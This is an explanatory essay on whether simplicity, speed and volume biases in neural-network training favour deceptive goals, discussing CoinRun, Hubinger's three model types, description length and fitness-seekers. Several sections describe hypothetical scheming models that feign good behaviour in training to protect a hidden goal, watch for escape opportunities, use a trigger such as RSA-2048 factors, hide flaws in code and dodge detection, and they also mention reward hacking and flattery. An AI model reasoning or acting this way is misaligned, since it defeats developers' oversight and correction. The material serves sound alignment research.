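# What simplicity, speed and volume arguments predict about the goals neural networks learn

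## Why training data can leave a model's goal undecided

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), so that the network scores better on a set of examples or earns more reward in some environment. Trained networks often act as if they had a goal, but several goals may fit the training data equally well. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, try to predict which goal a network will learn from the tendencies of training itself. According to simplicity arguments, training favours goals that take few bits to specify. According to speed arguments, it favours goals that need little computation, and according to volume arguments, it favours goals that occupy a large share of the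 space of possible weights.

### CoinRun

The standard small example of this problem comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to the reward its actions earn, to train agents on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Touching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the level, and nothing else earns a reward. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the agents became good at reaching it. When the researchers then moved the coin to random reachable spots, the agents mostly ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, still dodging enemies on the way.

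The reward contained no mistake, since the agent always earned it by getting coins. But "get the coin" and "go right" were both candidate goals, meaning goals that would produce the rewarded behaviour, because both led to the same actions on those levels. More generally, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives $U$ and $U'$ if they have the same set of optimal policies on every distribution of situations that training uses. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In an ambiguous environment, earning the highest possible reward does not determine which objective a policy serves, and neither does training on more levels of the same kind.

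Even "go right" is only one description of what the agents learned, since an agent heading for the tall wall at the end would behave the same way. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent continued through it in all 114 cases. The critic, the component that estimates future reward during training, had learned something different. Its estimates peaked at the wall and hardly changed whether or not a coin was visible. So two components of the same system, trained on the same levels, had learned different proxies for the coin.

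When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of training levels, agents went for it far more often. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over only the rightmost fifth of the level, and their agents learned to go for coins anywhere. Those training levels also fit a goal like "take the coin if it is in the last fifth, otherwise run right", so the data still left the goal undecided, but this time the agents learned the one the developers wanted.

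### Inductive bias, prior and posterior

Inductive bias decided the outcome in both cases. It is whatever makes training pick one solution over another that fits the data equally well. The idea is much older than deep learning. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) quotes Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples, and credits him with proving that a learner without such a basis can do no better than memorise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the bias in deep learning is largely implicit. Nobody designed the algorithm to have it, so researchers have to find out what it is.

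Guesses about which goal an agent will learn are unreliable. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem, matching colour over shape, 89% of the time. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used the same learning algorithm to train agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, but shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. A prediction that agents would follow colour because it is the "simpler" feature would have been right in the first experiment and wrong in the second.

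A convenient way to model an inductive bias is as a prior, a probability distribution over solutions before the data are counted. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior probability of each solution by its likelihood, which is how probable the data are if that solution is the true one, and rescales so that the results add up to one. The outcome is the posterior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior gives "go right" a probability of 0.75 and "get the coin" 0.25. On the original CoinRun levels each goal leads to the rewarded behaviour every time, so each has a likelihood of 1:

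$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{data}) = \frac{0.75 \times 1}{0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 1} = 0.75$$

The posterior equals the prior, and a million more such levels would not change it, because each multiplies both terms by 1. If we add a level with the coin somewhere else, and an agent running right bumps into the coin by accident in one such level out of five, the likelihood of "go right" falls to 0.2. Its posterior probability falls from 0.75 to 0.15/0.40, or 0.375, and after three such levels it is about 0.02. A few levels on which the two goals lead to different behavior therefore change the posterior more than any number on which they lead to the same behavior, which is roughly the pattern in the 2% experiment.

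SGD does not carry out this calculation, and whether its results look as if it did is an empirical question. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses findings that some networks, in some circumstances, behave as if they had a prior similar to the one implied by a common compression algorithm. It describes this as interesting and possibly significant, but argues that any such bias suits some kinds of data and not others.

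### Three goals that more data may not separate

Moving the coin worked because a developer could build a level on which the two goals led to different behaviour. In a 2022 talk published as *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger considered what happens when developers can no longer build such levels. He assumes training so varied, and so full of adversarial examples, that a model can score well only if it fully understands the training objective. Three kinds of model would still score well under this training.

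A model with the direct goal has the training objective itself written out in full in its weights. Hubinger calls such a model internally aligned. A model with a pointer goal ("corrigibly aligned" in the talk) has the goal of finding out what the training objective is and pursuing it. Its weights refer to the place in its picture of the world where the objective is described. Hubinger compares it to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is a good way to find its mother as long as she is what it sees first. The deceptive goal is an unrelated long-term goal, such as having as many paperclips as possible in the distant future. The picture of the world in a model with this goal includes the facts that it is in training and that training alters models that score badly, so the model does what earns reward in order to keep its goal intact until it can act on it.

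All three models would take the coin in a level where it has been moved. One would take it because its goal is to get coins, one because it has worked out that the developers want coins, and one because leaving the coin would lead the developers to change the model. Each has a likelihood of 1 on that level and on any other the developers might add, so the posterior over the three equals the prior. The debate about deceptive models therefore relies heavily on arguments about inductive bias.

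The likelihoods are equal only under strong assumptions, though. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimates a chance of about 25% that training capable, goal-directed models with standard methods would produce deceptive ones. The report points out that a model cannot use the deceptive strategy until it understands its situation. Until then, an unrelated long-term goal loses reward whenever it pulls the model away from its task, so the data count against that goal. A deceptive model also has to tell real opportunities from staged ones, and Hubinger expects that early deceptive models would sometimes fail to do so.

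The three kinds are also not exhaustive. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds models whose goal is reward itself, and "kludges", which are patchworks of narrow drives that together happen to earn full reward. Hubinger, too, expects real networks to be some mixture. The pure cases are useful because we can say fairly precisely how they differ.

### The three arguments

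The simplicity argument compares goals by description length, the number of bits in the shortest program, in a given language, that specifies the goal. The direct goal has to contain the whole training objective, which may be long, while a deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including one with a short description. Hubinger concludes that if training favours short descriptions, it will favour the deceptive goal when the training objective is complicated enough.

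The speed argument concerns how much computation a model performs to produce an output. A deceptive model has to reason from its own goal to the conclusion that it should behave well for now, while a model with the direct goal skips that step. A bias towards less computation therefore favours the direct goal most, and the pointer goal almost as much.

The volume of a behaviour is the probability that weights drawn from a stated distribution produce it. According to the volume argument, training tends to favour whatever has the most volume, and the deceptive goals together may have more volume than the direct goal because many long-term goals would lead to good behaviour in training. Critics dispute the inference from the number of goals to the probability of learning one.

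### Two ways to read "training favours"

All three arguments use the phrase "training favours", and Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of it. On the first reading, "contributors to reward", SGD selects only for reward. A simpler goal helps because it takes up fewer parameters (weights), which leaves more of them free for earning reward. On the second, "extra criteria", SGD is biased towards the simpler of two models even when both earn exactly the same reward. Only the second reading is about inductive bias in the proper sense.

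A formula makes the relation clearer. Say that training minimises

$$L(w) + \lambda\, C(w)$$

where $w$ is the weights, $L$ is the training loss (here, the reward the model fails to earn), $C$ is some further cost such as description length, and $\lambda$ sets how much that cost counts. The first reading sets $\lambda$ to zero, and $C$ matters only where a high $C$ happens to raise $L$. The second makes $\lambda$ positive. Hubinger's response, which Carlsmith reports, was that one can hold $C$ fixed and ask which model has the lowest loss, or hold the loss fixed and ask which has the lowest $C$, and that with the right constants these are the same question seen from two sides. Carlsmith was not persuaded that this makes the choice of approach irrelevant, and offered the case of a house buyer who hunts very hard for the lowest price and also has a few vague preferences that nobody understands.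 To predict which house that person buys, look at the prices. The reply seems right as far as it goes: the two questions are equivalent to someone who knows $\lambda$, and someone who does not know it has to decide which term to measure first.

The speed argument shows how easy it is to confuse the readings. In the discussion under *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, one commenter doubts that speed belongs in a prior, because slowness should count against a way of thinking only by lowering reward. The respondent agrees for some cases, such as an explicit penalty on long outputs, but not for the computation inside a single pass through the network's layers, where the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another and SGD may have its own bias towards shorter chains.

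The two readings call for different experiments. If simplicity matters only through reward, it should matter most when parameters are scarce. An experimenter would therefore train networks of increasing size, measure the loss that each goal leads to at each size, and check whether the preference for simple goals fades once there are parameters to spare. If simplicity is an extra criterion, the preference should persist even in networks with spare parameters. The experimenter would then compare only runs that reached the same loss, vary the strength of the supposed bias, and count how often each goal appears over many random starting points. A null result in the first experiment would not count against the second reading.

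### Path dependence

Every argument so far compares finished models and assumes that training selects among all of them, which may not be true. Path dependence is the degree to which the result of training depends on the order in which the model learns things. According to *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, if path dependence is low, one can reason with priors and ignore the details of training. If it is high, one has to work out what the network learns first and what that makes easier or harder to learn next. In that case, SGD won't reach a goal with a very short description if no series of small improvements leads to it.

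Hubinger's talk presented evidence for both high and low path dependence. Copies of the language model BERT sometimes generalised quite differently after further training on the same data, which suggests high path dependence. Grokking suggests the opposite. In grokking, a small network trains on arithmetic for a long time with poor results on new problems, then settles on the exact algorithm regardless of what it was doing before. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

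Later experiments fit neither extreme. Brown and Young trained 108 maze agents, each on one goal object or on two in succession, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, and when the two goal objects shared a colour or a shape, swapping the stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably. Yet a statistical model that ignored the order predicted the agents' choices nearly as well as one that used it. Order affected the agents' preferences, but much less than which objects they had trained on.

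The closest equivalent to CoinRun for language models is an experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two copies of one model on documents that explained the same set of cheese preferences differently. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies then received identical training on the cheese preferences alone. Afterwards, the first favoured affordable items in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. This shows that earlier training can determine how a model generalises from ambiguous data later. It is weaker evidence of path dependence, because the two copies had seen different documents, and an explanation based on priors can treat those documents as more data.

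In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a language model misbehave broadly. They kept the data fixed and varied the learning schedule. No schedule produced a clearly better-behaved model at a similar or lower loss, as low path dependence would predict, at least for this kind of training. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn only the narrow behaviour from such data, but that the broad behaviour is more stable and more efficient. They also note that experts surveyed beforehand had failed to predict emergent misalignment, which is a reason to distrust anyone's unaided intuition about which solution training will produce.

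### Divergent predictions

The simplicity and volume arguments can both predict the deceptive goal, so finding a deceptive model would not show which argument was right. An experimenter would need an intervention, a change to training that can actually be made, about which the two arguments make divergent predictions. Predictions diverge when one argument implies that the intervention will make a given goal more common and the other implies that it will make the goal less common or leave it equally common. Testing such predictions would show which argument was right.

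Four interventions matter most here. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, with a strength the experimenter can adjust. Parameter count sets how much a network can store. Limits on depth and run time, imposed through the number of layers or a cap on written reasoning, restrict how much the network can compute before it answers. Training length determines how long SGD keeps adjusting the weights, which can continue after the loss has mostly stopped falling.

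Adding layers to a network also adds parameters unless the experimenter makes each layer narrower to compensate, so a careless comparison of shallow and deep networks changes storage and computation together. Goals can also be hard to measure. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to see which goal their agents had learned, but no similar change exposes a deceptive goal in a model that can detect the test. Experiments on simplicity, speed and volume arguments therefore mostly use stand-in tasks, which have two or more solutions that give the same outputs on all the training data but different outputs on a test the researcher controls.

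## The simplicity argument: how many bits a goal takes to specify

To test whether training favours simpler goals, researchers first need a way to measure a goal's simplicity. Hubinger asks how much code it would take to write down a model's algorithm, an idea that description length makes exact.

### Description length and the choice of language

For an object $x$ and a programming language $A$, the description length is

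$$K_A(x) = \min\{\,|p| : A(p) = x\,\}$$

where $|p|$ is the length of a program $p$ in bits and $A(p)$ is what the program outputs when it runs in $A$. A million zeros have a short description, because a one-line loop prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record. Mathematicians also call this quantity Kolmogorov complexity, after Andrey Kolmogorov. No algorithm can compute it for every $x$, because a short program that is still running might yet stop with the right output. Nobody has measured the description length of "be honest" or "make paperclips", so the figures in this debate are estimates or illustrations.

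The same object can have a longer description in one language than in another. The invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two general-purpose languages $A$ and $B$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $x$,

$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le c$$

This is because putting an interpreter for $B$ in front of a program in $B$ turns it into a program in $A$, and the interpreter has the same length whatever $x$ is. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) applies the theorem to LISP and Python and treats the constant as irrelevant, which is reasonable for very long strings. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) points out that the constant can matter a great deal for short strings, since $c$ can be arbitrarily large. Kolmogorov, quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), supposed that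 estimates in "reasonable" languages would differ by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands".

Hundreds of bits may be a lot compared with the length of a goal's description. Changing the language can lengthen one goal's description and shorten another's by up to $c$ each, so the gap between them can change by up to $2c$. If $c$ is 300, a goal whose description is 500 bits shorter than its rival's in one language could have one 100 bits longer in another. Someone inventing a language could even give a chosen goal a tiny program, using a construction that *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes.

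Carlsmith is unsure whether one can ignore the constant in arguments about goals, and often prefers to count the parameters that a network uses to encode an algorithm. This "parameter simplicity" is harder to define exactly, but it requires no choice of programming language, and parameters are a resource that SGD has to allocate. Carlsmith also warns against calling a hypothesis simple merely because it has a high prior probability, since the claim that training favours simple goals would then have no content. For example, "the murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" because of facts about the suspects, not because it is simpler.

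### Hubinger's argument, premise by premise

Hubinger's argument starts by dividing a model into three parts: a world model, which holds what the model knows, an optimisation procedure, which finds ways to achieve things, and an objective. The description length of the whole is then roughly

$$K(\text{model}) \approx K(W) + K(O) + K(G)$$

for world model $W$, optimisation procedure $O$ and goal $G$.

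The next premise is that $K(W)$ and $K(O)$ are the same for all three kinds of model. Under the demanding training Hubinger assumes, every model has to understand the world and plan across many tasks, whatever its goal. This leaves only $K(G)$, which Hubinger compares using the shortest goal of each kind, reasoning that in a prior where every extra bit halves the probability, the shortest member is a good guide to the whole class. The last premise is that training favours the model with the shortest total description.

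For the direct goal, $G$ is the whole training objective. For the pointer goal, it is the shortest reference that always leads to that objective. For the deceptive goal, it is the shortest possible long-term goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest long-term goal takes 40 bits. If the training objective takes 20 bits, the direct goal is 20 bits shorter than the deceptive one. But suppose developers want an assistant that is honest, follows instructions, makes exceptions for dangerous requests and handles many special cases, and writing all this out takes 4,000 bits. The deceptive goal still takes 40 bits, however many clauses the developers add, because the model works out what training rewards while it is running instead of storing those clauses in its goal.

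The argument therefore predicts deception only when the training objective is complicated, as Hubinger accepts. In later work with co-authors, which Carlsmith cites, Hubinger judged "minimise next-token prediction error" to be about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. This is roughly the objective in pretraining, when language models learn to predict text, and Hubinger is comparatively optimistic about that stage. Human values are probably much more complicated, but developers may train on something much simpler, such as getting gold coins before a level ends.

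The 40 bits also have to specify that the goal is long-term, and there are arguments that this takes many extra bits and arguments that it takes none. One reader of the talk objected that some drives, such as a drive to start wrapping up near the end of a task, depend on timing and have no obvious extension into the distant future. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, an earlier statement of Hubinger's case, claims that limiting a goal to the present takes extra bits, since "care about apples in this episode but not others" contains a condition that "care about apples" lacks. The simplicity argument uses only the long-term goal that takes the fewest bits to specify, so it doesn't require every drive to extend easily. The reader's objection is a bigger problem for accounts in which SGD gradually extends whatever drives the model already has.

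### Does a model split into these parts?

Hubinger uses the three parts as a concrete picture to reason with, but doubts that real models will look like that. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* is even more cautious. It uses "motivation" to describe patterns in what a model does, without assuming that the network has a separate mechanism corresponding to them. If there is no such mechanism, $K(G)$ isn't the description length of any part of the network.

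Even if the split holds, the other two parts may differ in length. A deceptive model has to reason about why reward is useful to it and when to stop behaving well, and Carlsmith suggests that this reasoning could require extra parameters. Hubinger argues that it takes extra computation but no extra code, because any optimisation procedure good enough for hard tasks can already work out that a model with a long-term goal should behave well for now, just as it works out any other plan.

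That is a good answer for a program, which can call the same routine repeatedly, but it is less convincing for a neural network. Each layer of a standard network has its own weights, so performing the same operation at three different depths within one pass requires three sets of weights. Extra steps of reasoning can therefore require more parameters even when they would not make a program longer.

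According to *The behavioral selection model*, people who discuss simplicity priors have usually meant the simplicity of the goal alone, rather than that of all the weights involved in pursuing it. But SGD adjusts weights, so a simplicity bias in SGD would be a bias about weights. A goal that takes few bits to state but requires complicated weights to pursue therefore has no clear advantage.

A bias towards simplicity may not extend to goals. Hubinger argues that networks generalise well because they favour simple solutions and real-world data tend to have simple explanations. Carlsmith replies that this explains a preference for simple beliefs better than a preference for simple goals. A simple theory of how coins fall is more likely to be true than a complex one, but goals are not true or false. The bias might still extend to goals, just as a person might prefer a simple morality without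 believing in moral facts. But evidence that networks find simple patterns in data is only indirect evidence that they will acquire simple goals.

### The pointer objection

A more damaging objection accepts the three parts and disputes the sum. The lengths of the parts add up to the length of the whole only if each part may use the parts before it:

$$K(W, O, G) \approx K(W) + K(O \mid W) + K(G \mid W, O)$$

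Here $K(G \mid W, O)$ is the length of the shortest program for the goal given the world model and the optimisation procedure, and the approximation holds up to a small logarithmic term. A model that already has a concept of honesty can pursue honesty by referring to that concept instead of defining it again, so the 4,000 bits in the example above may shrink to a few dozen.

A commenter on Hubinger's talk made essentially this objection. A deceptive model has to know what training rewards to get through training. If its world model contains the training objective, a model with a pointer goal can have the same world model and a goal that points to the objective in it. The deceptive model's goal also points to something in the world model, such as paperclips, so the two goals should take about the same number of bits to specify, however complicated the training objective is.

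The argument continued in the comments on *Sticky goals*, a follow-up post in which Hubinger proposed experiments on how easily training replaces an existing goal. Hubinger replied that the deceptive model can build a pointer to the training objective whenever it needs one, so it needs the pointer only in its activations, the temporary values a network computes while processing an input. He argued that a model with the pointer goal must store the pointer in its weights, where it counts towards description length. The commenter answered that the deceptive model's weights must still contain the procedure for building the pointer, and that the other model could have the same procedure and a goal of pursuing whatever the procedure outputs.

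After a conversation with Hubinger, the commenter reported agreeing if path dependence is low and only simplicity counts, so that the world model is very short, perhaps only a model of physics. Such a world model does not represent honesty or what developers want, so a pointer has nothing to refer to. A model that reliably pursues the training objective would therefore have to specify it in full, whereas a model with a simple long-term goal can leave everything else, including the existence of the developers and what they reward, for the optimisation procedure to derive at run time.

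These assumptions fit the shortest program better than they fit any network that people train. Deriving human wishes from physics on every input would take an enormous amount of computation, and real networks instead store many concepts in their weights. In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith observes that current AI systems have to understand helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early in their development, and argues that this makes those concepts more likely to structure the systems' motivations. The pointer objection is strong when the concepts are in the weights.

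The pointer still takes some bits to specify. Hubinger notes that a model could end up pointing to whatever a certain computer has stored, whatever a certain person says, or whatever the head of the company says. These agree most of the time, and training has to single out the right one. *Sticky goals* claims that this gets harder as the training objective becomes more complex. The pointer's length could still grow slowly, though. If the world model already contains the right concept and the pointer only has to pick it out from a set of alternatives, doubling the number of alternatives adds one bit. The direct goal, written out in full, grows by the whole length of every new clause. The pointer needs many bits only if the world model lacks the right concept and the goal has to include a definition of it.

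### How much the deceptive goal saves

Carlsmith tries to estimate the saving, starting with the case most favourable to the argument, in which a goal contains its own full copy of a concept. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. That leaves about a million parameters for each. A deceptive goal that took only one parameter to specify would save 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the network.

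If goals are pointers, the saving is much smaller. Carlsmith supposes that a model has $2^{50}$ concepts, about a quadrillion, that could serve as goals. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own label, so the average pointer in an efficient scheme needs no more than 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a deceptive goal could save at most 50 parameters over a goal with an average pointer, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

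Simple concepts don't obviously take fewer bits to point to than complex ones. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese aesthetic of imperfect and impermanent things. The second concept may take more parameters to represent, but once a network has both, a goal of the form "go for that" looks equally long for each. The lengths would differ if networks stored concepts in something like a numbered list. In Carlsmith's example, the training objective is at position 12,634 and reward is at position 35,364, while some suitable long-term goal is among the first hundred. Written in binary, these positions take 14 bits, 16 bits and at most 7 bits, so the deceptive model's goal would take at least 7 fewer bits than either of the others. Carlsmith puts little trust in the list, but thinks the best version of the simplicity argument is that a deceptive model can have whichever long-term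 goal takes the fewest bits to point to, while the other kinds of model have much less choice.

Whether 7 or 50 bits is a small saving depends on how simplicity affects training. On the "contributors to reward" reading, 50 spare parameters in a trillion would hardly matter. On the "extra criteria" reading, SGD might behave like a prior in which each extra bit halves a goal's probability. A 7-bit saving would then make the deceptive goal 128 times as likely as its rival, and a 50-bit saving would make it about a quadrillion times as likely. Carlsmith's fractions are a good answer to the argument on the first reading, but they don't answer it on the second.

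The choice of language is a bigger problem for the "extra criteria" reading. If reasonable languages can differ by hundreds of bits, a lead of 50 bits in one may be a deficit in another, and nobody knows which language, if any, matches the bias of SGD. Hubinger is also unsure how large the lead is. If the deceptive goal is ahead by 10 bits, a modest change such as combining several models might overcome the lead, whereas a lead of 10,000 bits could require a fundamental change in how people train models. He would be surprised if the gap were only one or two bits in either direction. A lead of 10,000 bits would probably survive a change of language, but it is hard to reconcile with Carlsmith's estimate for pointers.

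Carlsmith concludes that, other things being equal, deceptive models probably can have simpler goals than the alternatives, but that the differences may be quite small once a model understands the world well.

### Which deceptive goal?

The simplicity argument also predicts what a deceptive model would want. If SGD selects strongly for simple goals and the path it takes doesn't matter, then training should produce the simplest long-term goal available, whatever the training task was. Carlsmith uses "maximize hydrogen" as a stand-in for that goal. An agent trained only to collect gold coins would then end up wanting as much hydrogen as possible, even though hydrogen never mattered in its training.

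Carlsmith finds this hard to believe, partly because he doubts that the path training takes can be ignored. Most accounts of deceptive models describe goals with some connection to training, such as getting gold things for all time. A defender of the simplicity argument could say that concepts which mattered in training come to take fewer bits to specify as goals. But the training objective and reward mattered more than almost anything else, so the same would apply to them. The deceptive goal could still be simpler, but by a smaller margin.

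Strong selection for simplicity also weakens the motive for deception. If SGD keeps simplifying a deceptive model's goal however the model behaves, good behaviour doesn't protect the goal, and a model that understands this has less reason to pretend. Hubinger suggested to Carlsmith that the model might instead reason that it could be the one the inductive bias favours, in which case it should also keep its loss low. Carlsmith was not convinced, because a model that can tell its goal is not the simplest possible can also tell that it is not the favoured model.

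### Goals aimed at being selected

Models whose goal is reward itself belong to a wider family, called fitness-seekers, whose goals may be just as simple as a deceptive model's. Alex Mallen describes this family in *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026 by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. A fitness-seeker's goal is to be selected, or something that leads very directly to being selected. Possible goals include high reward on the current episode (one complete attempt at a task), a high return on each individual action, or influence over what the AI system does after its release. For a deceptive model, being selected is only a means to some other goal.

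Mallen argues that both have "a kind of simplicity", because each has a single goal that applies in every context. Training might favour such a goal because it reinforces a widely applicable pattern in more situations than a narrow one. Kludges would lack this advantage because they need a separate drive for each kind of situation. Examples of such drives in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* include writing the expected test answers into code and flattering the user. The advantage may be slight, though, since developers might use only a handful of kinds of reward, and a kludge would then need only one drive for each.

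Simplicity helps much less in choosing between a fitness-seeker and a deceptive model, because which one is simpler depends on what one measures. If only the goal counts, the deceptive model may be simpler, since its goal can be whatever is easiest to specify. Hubinger thought that reward would be fairly complicated to specify, because it could mean the output of a mathematical function, the value held in certain transistors, or several other things. Carlsmith did not see why reward should be much more complicated than next-token prediction error, which Hubinger considers simple.

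If simplicity is measured over the whole network, the fitness-seeker may be simpler. According to Redwood Research, a deceptive model also needs some computation to conclude that it should seek selection only while this serves its long-term goal. If seeking selection never conflicts with that goal in training, the circuitry for this condition may degrade, leaving a fitness-seeker. Hubinger claims that a general optimisation procedure can derive such reasoning without dedicated code. If this is true of networks, most of the difference in simplicity would disappear.

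In May 2026, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reported that the misalignment of current models, though still somewhat incoherent, increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. This trend fits a bias towards simple networks better than a bias towards simple goals alone, but it is weak evidence for either, because a capable deceptive model would try to hide its goal. Models might also learn to pursue reward because training has often reinforced reward-seeking, whether or not that goal is simple.

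## The speed argument: how much computation a goal costs at run time

According to the speed argument, the run-time computation that keeps a deceptive goal's description short also counts against that goal. How much it counts depends on which kind of computation training penalizes and how many bits of added description length would carry the same penalty.

### Serial steps, total operations and written reasoning

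Serial steps are operations that must run one after another because each needs the previous result. Total operations also include work done in parallel. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but only ten rounds if each round adds the remaining numbers in pairs. In a neural network, the number of layers limits the serial steps, while widening the layers adds operations without adding steps. A commenter on Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) therefore objected to treating a model's size as a measure of its speed, arguing that networks of equal depth are about equally fast whatever their width.

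The third kind of computation is written reasoning. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token they write, which is a word or piece of a word, takes another full pass through the network, so longer reasoning adds both serial steps and operations. A single pass runs through every layer whatever the input, so extra reasoning inside a pass doesn't slow the model down. It does occupy parts of the network that could have been working on the task.

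*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) explains that it also matters whether training favours a low maximum or a low average number of computation steps. Suppose hard tasks need 1,000 steps and easy ones need 200. A model with a maximum of 1,000 steps then has 800 to spare on every easy task, and can use them for deceptive planning, which would raise its average but not its maximum.

When a program is written as a circuit of logic gates, the number of gates measures both the total operations it performs and how much there is to describe. A bias towards small circuits therefore combines a bias towards speed with a bias towards simplicity. Hubinger sees this as an advantage because nobody has to decide how to weight the two, but doesn't know whether the weighting implied by circuit size would count against deception.

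### What a deceptive model has to work out

Once a deceptive model has reasoned from "I want paperclips" to "I should do well here", it still has to work out what doing well requires. Carlsmith adds that it has to keep checking whether it is time to stop behaving well. It may also work against its developers in the meantime, for instance by hiding flaws in the code it writes, and it then needs further reasoning to avoid being caught.

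Carlsmith thinks deciding to behave well is plausibly easy for a capable model, but that checking for chances to escape could be much harder. He compares the model to someone considering a coup in a state where the police watch everyone, set traps and control much of the information people receive. A model that waits too long gives its developers time to improve their methods, while one that thinks too much about escape loses reward because it is distracted from its task. Sabotage is harder still. A spy on the Manhattan Project could work like any other employee if he only had to pretend to be loyal, but not if he also had to sabotage the project. A deceptive model can avoid this extra difficulty by not sabotaging anything until it escapes, though it may help its developers in the meantime.

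Memory can reduce the computation a model needs to make decisions. If a model stores the conclusion "do well in training" in its weights, it no longer has to derive it in every episode, but the stored conclusion takes up parameters. Carlsmith points out that SGD might then keep the conclusion and discard the goal that led to it. A deceptive model avoids this problem if it has a memory outside the weights that lasts across episodes, because it can derive the conclusion once and reuse it in all later episodes. The result of checking for an opportunity is harder to store, since it can change. Developers can also make this checking require more computation by testing for deception more thoroughly.

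### The three programs

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a post from April 2022, frames the argument as a comparison of three short programs. All three contain the same knowledge of the world and the same optimiser, a routine that tries possible actions and keeps the best.

The honest program stores a rule for recognising what each training environment rewards, and optimises for that. Its stored objective only has to match the rewarded one in training, so the program may still behave badly elsewhere. The slow deceptive program stores only the simplest possible goal. In each episode it considers the world outside training, concludes that it must pass training to get there, works out what the current environment rewards, and only then begins the task.

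The fast deceptive program stores both goals and a test for choosing between them. It might check whether its surroundings contain the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor at present, so developers could not fake them. Until it finds the factors, the program optimises for the stored training objective without working out why it should.

| Program | Description length, apart from the shared parts | Run-time cost, apart from doing the task |
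|---|---|---|
| Honest | Training objective | Reading the stored objective |
| Slow deceptive | Simplest goal, and code that connects the task to the outside world | Planning in the outside world, and working out the training objective |
| Fast deceptive | Training objective, simplest goal and test | Running the test, and reading the stored objective |

The fast deceptive program is longer than the honest one and also slower, if only slightly. No way of balancing bits against time can put it ahead. The slow deceptive program may be shorter than the honest one, but it takes more time, so the comparison depends on the exchange rate. With $g$ as the number of bits that one unit of run-time cost is worth, a combined prior gives each program $m$ a probability proportional to

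$$2^{-(c(m) + g\,t(m))}$$

where $c(m)$ is its description length and $t(m)$ its run-time cost. The slow deceptive program is more probable than the honest one if

$$c(\text{honest}) - c(\text{slow}) > g\,\big(t(\text{slow}) - t(\text{honest})\big)$$

That is, the bits it saves must exceed the extra time multiplied by the exchange rate. The post has this inequality reversed, but the rest of its argument is consistent with the version above.

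### How large the exchange rate might be

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* suggests that storing a fact usually takes fewer resources than rediscovering it every time, because rediscovery means considering several wrong candidates on the way. For example, programmers have spent years finding better rules of thumb for chess programs, and making up for a few years of that work through faster searching takes an exponential increase in computation. The post calls this intuition vague and asks for other people's estimates.

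Other examples suggest different rates. According to *Musings on the Speed Prior*, the human brain has a great deal of memory but performs serial steps slowly, so it can store things more easily than it can derive them. The laws of physics are the opposite, since the standard model of particle physics fits on a page but simulating quantum systems takes an enormous amount of computation. A learner that weighted speed too heavily would do badly at predicting physics.

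Such a learner would also generalise badly. Hubinger imagines training a model to predict the motion of balls in a box, where most balls in the training examples hit only their near neighbours. The simplest rule checks every pair of balls for a collision, while a faster one checks only neighbours and fails once the balls mix. The fastest model is a table of memorised answers. A usable prior therefore has to give simplicity some weight. Hubinger's main doubt about the speed argument is whether, under such a prior, the time an honest model saves would outweigh the extra bits needed to describe it.

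### Objections to the programs

One commenter on the 2022 post objected that the post is meant to predict what kind of optimiser training produces, but each of its programs already contains an optimiser that accepts any goal. Training would have to produce that component too, and nobody knows how to train a general optimiser with the goals left out. The author replied that the programs are only a simplification, and that any optimiser has some minimum size, whether or not it has a separable core. The comparison between pursuing an objective directly and pursuing it deceptively would then apply at whatever size that is.

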